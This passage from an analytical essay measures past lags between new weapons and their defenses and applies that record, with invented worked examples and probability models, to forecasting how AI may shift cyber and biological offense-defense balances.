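The cruisers are his weakest evidence, because he gives no development times and has to judge which ships were a leap forward. He counts the arrival of guided missiles (1958), nuclear power (1961) and the Aegis system (1983), which the United States developed so that its ships could deal with many incoming missiles at once. Someone who counted later improvements to Aegis as leaps too would see a steadier pace.

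Alach gives three causes for the slowdown. The threat faded when the Cold War ended, and Russia could no longer afford new systems. Governments and their procurement offices grew larger and more cautious. The technology also became harder to develop, partly because the number of connections between components grows faster than the number of components. Two components have one connection, four have six, and six have 15. He admits that the end of the Cold War can't fully explain the slowdown, since it began in the mid-1970s and Ronald Reagan's large increase in military spending did not reverse it.

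Alach also found exceptions. Computer memory grew about 5,000-fold between the F-15 and the F-22, and armies fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan developed mine-resistant vehicles quickly because they needed them at once. He defends measuring fighters, tanks and cruisers on the grounds that armed forces still spend most of their effort on such platforms, though he acknowledges that critics could liken this to judging twentieth-century transport by the horse carriage.

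Alach's gaps measure how long a state takes to build a weapon and stop before any enemy responds, so they are not vulnerability windows. They are still relevant because many counters are themselves aircraft, missiles or ships. If these take longer to build than they once did, a ten-year lag was slower by the standards of 1940 than by those of 2000. The P-51 took two years or less to develop, while the F-22 took 24. A researcher can therefore divide each lag by the usual development time for a comparable system from the same period, to see whether the defenders were slow by its standards. This adds another disputable number, since the F-22's 24 years are counted from its first requirements, and counting from the request for proposals gives 19.

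### Recent windows against old ones

Comparing the average length of closed windows across eras can make lags appear to shorten when nothing has changed. Suppose that in every decade half of all windows last 2 years and half last 20. All the windows from the 1960s have closed, and they average 11 years. Among windows that opened since 2016, only the two-year ones have had time to close, so the closed ones average 2 years.

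The solution is to compare both groups over a period that every window has had time to complete. In this example, 50 percent of the windows in each era closed within five years. The Kaplan-Meier estimate can still include windows younger than five years, using data on each up to its present age.

### Rich and poor defenders

Weaker defenders usually have longer lags, and Thomson and colleagues note a similar pattern in medicine, where new practices often spread more slowly in health systems that lack resources. The most useful comparison matches defenders who faced the same weapon, as in these invented cases:

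| Weapon | Rich defender's lag | Poor defender's lag | Poor ÷ rich |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 4 years | 4 |
| B | 2 years | 9 years | 4.5 |
| C | 3 years | 20 years | 6.7 |
| D | 6 years | open at 25 years | at least 4.2 |

The median lag is 2 years for the rich defenders and 9 for the poor ones. The median of all eight lags is 4 years, which predicts neither group well. The last column is more informative because it compares rich and poor defenders facing the same weapon, which removes differences in how hard the weapons are to stop. In every pair, the poor defender took at least four times as long. But there are only four pairs, and if wealth made no difference, the same group would take longer in all four one time in eight.

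### When to keep cases apart

Lags whose start or end points are defined by different rules should not be averaged together, even if they look similar. Lags for nuclear and conventional weapons should also be averaged separately, because a pooled average would mostly reflect the proportion of nuclear cases on the list.

Splitting the lags into too many categories leaves only one or two in each group, which makes the comparisons worthless. A researcher should split on a trait chosen in advance, and pool the groups when there is no sign that the trait matters. RAND's researchers looked for such signs in the software flaws they studied. According to The Intercept, they found that neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs were more likely than others to be fixed quickly.

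Counting related cases separately can change the median. Suppose a table has twelve rows for different long-range missiles, all open after about 60 years, and four unrelated windows that closed after 1, 2, 3 and 5 years. Three-quarters of the sixteen windows are still open, so the table has no median. If the twelve missiles share one row, there are five windows and the median is 3 years. Neither answer is wrong, but the twelve rows record one unsolved problem, so the researcher should count it once unless defenders had to find a separate defense against each missile.

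## What past lags can tell us about AI

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether it will help attackers more than defenders, and some look to military history for an answer. They worry that general-purpose AI systems, which write software and answer expert questions in many sciences, might open a vulnerability window by helping someone break into a power company's computers or make a dangerous virus before anyone has a defense. But few of them have measured past windows, and most argue about the offense-defense balance instead.

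### War deaths since 1400

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argued that new technology has rarely shifted the balance much. His main evidence was a graph of global war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013. The rate varied a great deal from year to year but had almost no long-run trend. It was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. He also noted that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without giving any country a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, and that reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. He therefore thinks that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

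His explanation, which he calls underdeveloped, is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier may change little, because everyone needs to do both.

Critics replied that deaths in war do not measure the offense-defense balance, which is specific to a particular attacker, defender and objective. The theory also predicts that there should be more wars when attacking is easy, and that wars should last longer when defending is easy, as the First World War did. Either could raise the death rate, so the rate could stay flat even if the balance shifted a lot.

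Yearly totals also hide short windows. The V-1's eleven-week window would not show up on the graph, because the Second World War killed millions of people in the same year. The atomic bomb's window has been open since 1945, but it does not show up either, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since that August. Gwern, a commenter on Tabarrok's post, noted that perhaps fewer than ten states have ever been able to consider building the most destructive nuclear weapons that physicists think possible. Nine states that declined would be weak evidence about a tenth. If each had a 20 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that none did would be 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 13 percent.

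Ben Stewart, another commenter, named cases Tabarrok had not discussed, such as the cannon that ended the advantage of castles, and the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War. He agreed that such shifts may have little effect on how often states fight. But he thought they could matter more for terrorists, who can use a cheap weapon to force very expensive defenses on everyone else. Wei Dai added that the argument that attackers must also defend themselves does not apply to someone who wants to destroy the world.

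The flat death rate is decent evidence that better weapons have not made the world steadily more violent, but it is poor evidence about lags, because a balance that always recovers may still take decades to do so. One commenter said the Mongols' logistics gave them a 60-year lead. When others caught up, it was too late to help the peoples the Mongols had conquered in that time.

### Where AI might favor attackers

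Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI company) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that attackers have the advantage in two areas. One is biology, where they expect cures for engineered diseases to take longer to develop than the diseases themselves, and a self-replicating agent to spread in the meantime. Many natural viruses still have no cure.

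The other area is critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, which often run on software with known flaws for years or decades. Operators may be unable to stop the machinery to install a fix, the company that made the software may have closed, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Hendrycks and colleagues call this delay patch lag. They contrast these systems with the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates. The same flaw can therefore leave one defender with a window of days and another with a window of decades.

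Their historical precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which never produced a shield against nuclear missiles. That case supports their argument better in biology than in computing, because a single escaped pathogen could be as bad as a single nuclear warhead, while most successful cyberattacks do limited harm. Their claim that an attacker needs to find only one overlooked flaw is also incomplete. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an interim update to an assessment by a large international group of experts, attackers commonly need several actions to complete an attack, and defenders may detect any of them.

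Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that an overall verdict is possible or useful. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do, and found that AI might strengthen some, weaken others, and leave the rest unchanged. He finds the word "balance" as ambiguous in cyberspace as it is elsewhere. He also cites cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million. He prefers to ask whether AI shifts the balance and how to push it toward defense.

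According to an essay on the blog The Course Correct, a defense against one enemy can open a vulnerability window for another. In its invented example, a country builds walls that no army can cross. Its neighbor has secretly stored a contagious weapon but never used it for fear that the disease would spread back over the border. The walls remove that fear. A table of lags would record when the walls stopped armies but not the danger they created.

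*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second full edition of this expert assessment, finds strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI in cyberattacks. It leaves open whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because a rise in recorded attacks can also come from better detection. Tests may overstate an AI system's abilities if it saw the questions in training, or understate them if the testers failed to bring out its full ability. The report also leaves open how to shift the balance toward defense, and it cites a study that suggests attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

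### When the AI window for cyberattacks opens

To add AI to a table of lags, a researcher has to choose a start date. This is harder than it was for stealth aircraft because the same AI capability can reach its developer, a few approved customers, the paying public and everyone else at different times.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. But in April the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. In July it reported that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier (the most capable models at the time) on cyber tasks.

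Adding 4 to 7 months to April gives a projected date for open availability of August to November 2026. The projection is rough because the institute measured the gap across a range of cyber tasks, and the gap may be wider for the longest ones.

The table below uses three invented dates to show how much the start date matters. It assumes that approved organizations received the model one month after the demonstration, that the public could buy access two months after that, and that an effective defense arrives in April 2027.

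| Start date | Month | Lag to April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | April 2026 (reported) | 12 months |
| Restricted release | May 2026 (invented) | 11 months |
| General release | July 2026 (invented) | 9 months |
| Open availability | August to November 2026 (projected) | 5 to 8 months |

The longest lag is more than twice the shortest, as it was for stealth. Measuring from fielding determines which lag to use only once the researcher has specified the attacker. A government working with a leading developer might have the capability from the first demonstration. A criminal group might have to wait for general release, or for open availability if the developer's safeguards block its requests.

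According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of the effects of releasing open-weight models, using a model effectively requires computing power, data, people and working procedures as well as access to the model. The fielding date for a criminal group would therefore fall some time after it could download the model.

First combat use gives yet another date. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80 to 90 percent of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. The report came five months before the first demonstration of the full simulated attack. A window for partly automated attacks was already open, so a researcher needs to say how much of an attack the AI must carry out for the case to count.

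Defenders can also start preparing when a developer releases a sensitive product only to vetted organizations, as some do. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), defenders with privileged access could shift the balance their way if they automated repair, detection and response on a large scale. By the dates in the table, they would have three to six months before the capability became openly available. That is plenty of time for a browser maker, but the operator of a water plant that updates its software once a decade would gain almost nothing.

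The short gap to open availability would also make a long lag more dangerous. If defenders needed three years to respond to a capability that spread to everybody after seven months, every attacker could use it for the remaining 29 months, whereas a capability that only one country had would threaten only that country's enemies during those three years.

### What eight comparable cases could support

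Suppose a researcher has found eight past windows comparable with the coming AI window and wants to know whether the AI window will outlast them all. If nothing distinguishes the nine windows in advance, each is equally likely to be the longest, so the chance that the AI window will be the longest is one in nine, or about 11 percent. This calculation doesn't depend on how long lags usually are or how much they vary.

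With n past cases, the chance that the next window sets a record is 1/(n + 1). It takes 19 cases to bring that chance down to 5 percent and 99 to reach 1 percent, so a historian with eight cases cannot call a record-breaking window very unlikely.

The same reasoning works for other places in the ranking. In the invented set of eight lags used earlier, six windows had closed, the longest after 12 years, and two were still open after 30 and 80 years. A ninth window would have a one in three chance of ranking among the longest three of the nine, and so of lasting more than 12 years. Nobody can calculate the chance that it will outlast all eight by a particular date, because nobody knows when the two open windows will close. The ranking also doesn't show whether a record-breaking window would beat the old record by a month or by a century.

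AI might also open more than one window. If it opened five, each comparable with the eight in the record, there would be a 5/13 (38 percent) chance that the longest of the 13 was a new one. This matters to a government because the worst window may cause most of the harm.

These figures are in addition to the usual uncertainty of small samples, and they are wrong if the eight cases are famous ones whose lags were unusually long. They also depend heavily on the AI window being comparable to the others. If a researcher has any reason to expect it to be longer, the chance is not one in nine.

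### Is AI comparable with earlier weapons?

If AI speeds up attackers and defenders equally, lags should shrink too. But some work may not speed up. In a comment on Tabarrok's post, finm suggested that a fixed delay in defense might go unnoticed until attacks became much faster, though he was not sure he believed it. The table gives an invented example in which AI makes everything ten times faster except installing the defense.

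| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time between new methods of attack | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Time to devise a defense | 2 months | 0.2 months |
| Time to install it | 1 month | 1 month |
| Lag | 3 months | 1.2 months |
| Share of the time with an open window | 25% | 100% |

The lag falls by more than half, yet the defenders go from being exposed a quarter of the time to all the time. A historian who looked only at lags would conclude that the defenders' position had improved. To be useful for thinking about AI, a record of past windows therefore needs to include how often new ones opened.

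More frequent attacks may still be manageable. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, modeled a target with n layers of defense, such as passwords, firewalls and monitoring. If each layer fails with probability p, and N independent attacks all have to get through every layer, the chance of at least one success is

L = 1 − (1 − p<sup>n</sup>)<sup>N</sup>

If ten weak layers of defense each fail 43 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five attacks succeeds is about one in a thousand. Keeping the same chance against a million attacks takes only about 25 layers, because each extra layer cuts the expected number of successes by more than half.

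However, this result holds only if the layers stay as strong as they were. If AI also made the attackers cleverer, so that each layer failed 60 percent of the time, a million attacks on 25 layers would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success. The layers also have to fail independently, and Britain's defenses against the V-1 did not do so over Manchester.

Britain could not use V-1s to defend London against V-1s, but software defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers to find flaws and then repair them. In this field, matching an attacker's capability therefore comes close to having a defense. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition an AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organizers had planted in real software. Google has also used an AI agent to find a serious flaw in a widely used database program.

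Defenders cannot always use AI tools as freely as attackers can. A hospital needs to know that a tool will not damage its systems, and there are no standard ways to check, whereas an attacker can accept a tool that often fails. In biology, the overlap between offense and defense is much smaller, because knowing how a pathogen works is not enough to produce a vaccine. Tabarrok's explanation, that attackers must also defend themselves, is less reassuring in biology if the attacker does not care about surviving.

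Human delays also slowed earlier defenders, who had to build guns and train crews. With AI, the difference may be that defenses become quick to devise but remain slow to install. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the time available to repair a software flaw after its public disclosure has already shrunk to days in some cases. An infrastructure operator that needs years to install a repair will miss that deadline even if someone writes the repair quickly.

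For every AI window, the researcher should therefore record both when someone first had a working defense and when the named defender had installed it. Large technology companies spend heavily to stay at the front of cyberdefense, but *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses its concern on organizations further behind. For them, the records of how slowly past defenses spread may be the most useful part of history, because installing defenses is the step AI changes least.

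The gunners who defended London against the V-1 saw results every day and could fail thousands of times while they improved. Defenders against ordinary cyberattacks can also learn from frequent failures, so the V-1 is a fair comparison for those attacks. A deadly engineered disease might do so much harm that defenders would get only one trial.

The damage would also grow during the lag. If an outbreak doubled every week unchecked, 100 cases would become more than 800 million in 23 weeks. Even the first COVID-19 vaccine took about 47 weeks to reach authorization in Britain. Quarantine would slow such an outbreak, and no disease keeps doubling at that rate through a whole population, but a 47-week lag is still more dangerous when the attack reproduces itself. Chris Said, commenting on Tabarrok's post, added that a vaccine for each of hundreds of engineered viruses would not be a practical defense.

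The historical record cannot include a disaster that left no historians. A long list of vulnerability windows that civilization survived therefore doesn't show that such disasters are unlikely, because survivors would find a list like that either way.

### A model of rising investment

Researchers can also work out how greater investment affects each side, which avoids the question of whether cases are comparable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, start from a function that gives the attacker's expected success for any levels of investment by the attacker and defender. They then ask what happens when both sides increase their investment in equal proportion. Writers who say that an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage usually assume that this ratio holds for armies of any size, but it need not.

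One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker's effort is enough to find A of them at random, and the defender's is enough to find D. While neither side has found them all, the expected number of zero days is

A × (N − D) ÷ N

The other model represents a ground invasion. The defender spreads its army along a front with ten possible points of attack, and the attacker secretly concentrates its forces at a few of them. At most one unit can fight at each point, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. The table applies both models to opponents that invest equally.

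| Units invested by each side | Zero days the attacker holds (10 flaws) | Units that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both columns more investment at first helps the attacker, who can exploit gaps that the defender has not covered. Later it helps the defender, who eventually covers everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They show that it follows whenever four conditions hold:

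- A defender who fully covers a point stops attacks there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and has some success if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to block every path would get in each other's way. In the example used for Nitze's test, two interceptors for each missile let 9 missiles in 100 through. If both sides multiply their forces by ten, 90 get through, and the attacker's success never starts to fall as the forces grow. It is less certain whether swarms of defensive drones could cover every path around a target.

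AI that finds software flaws acts like an increase in investment by both attackers and defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect it to favor attackers for a while and defenders in the long run, provided defenders come to find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. The near-term effect is ambiguous, though, because automated tools might find the same flaws for both sides more often than human experts do. That would help defenders, since a flaw that both sides know about is no longer a zero day.

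The attacker's advantage peaks when each side has found half of the flaws. A researcher could estimate how far real software is from that point by having two teams search the same program separately. If one team finds 60 flaws, the other finds 50, and 10 are on both lists, then the first team found a fifth of the second team's flaws. It has probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total near 300. Both teams would be below half, so further equal investment by attackers and defenders would still favor attackers. If both teams use similar tools, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

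The model also treats every flaw defenders find as fixed, but patches lag behind discovery. Suppose defenders install repairs for only a share f of the flaws they find. With equal investments of x on each side, the attacker can use x(1 − fx/N) flaws. With ten flaws and f at 70 percent, the attacker still has three usable flaws after both sides have found all ten. If f is below half, the number of usable flaws keeps rising as x grows, so better tools always help the attacker. A water plant with very old software may never reach the stage where further investment by both sides reduces the attacker's usable flaws.

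AI may also add flaws by helping people write more software. If the number of flaws doubles along with both sides' ability to find them, each side still finds the same share, and the attacker has twice as many zero days.

The model shows which conditions matter better than a count of cases does, and researchers can measure some of those conditions now. Its weakness is that all investment takes effect in a single round, with no measure of calendar time, so it can suggest that a window will eventually close but not when.

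### For and against using the record

The best argument for using past lags is that a forecaster who ignores history must rely on a model with its own untested assumptions, or on a vivid story about an attack. People have often wrongly thought a new weapon unstoppable. Even finm, who finds some of the stories about AI compelling, conceded that the record of earlier technology counts against them. History is also a useful guide to the steps that AI may not change, such as persuading an organization to install an existing defense. In cybersecurity, where attacks are frequent and most do limited harm, defenders can learn from failure much as the London gunners did. Recent software flaws, which are numerous and have recorded dates, would make a better sample there than eight weapons from different centuries.

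The best argument for setting the record aside is that the eight cases provide the least evidence about the windows that matter most, the rare ones that are very long or very destructive. Even if the balance between attack and defense later recovers, that does not help against an attacker who needs only a temporary advantage to do permanent damage. Past attackers mostly wanted to survive, and most of their weapons did not reproduce themselves.

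A forecaster can give the record partial weight. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the eight past cases are comparable with the AI window. If they are, the chance that the AI window will outlast them all is 1 in 9, and if they are not, the forecaster puts it at 1 in 2. The overall chance that it will outlast them all is then 0.8 × 1/9 + 0.2 × 1/2, or about 19 percent, and more than half of that comes from the possibility that the record does not apply. Raising the number of past cases from eight to 19 would lower the figure only to 14 percent, while raising confidence in the eight from 80 to 95 percent would lower it to 13 percent.
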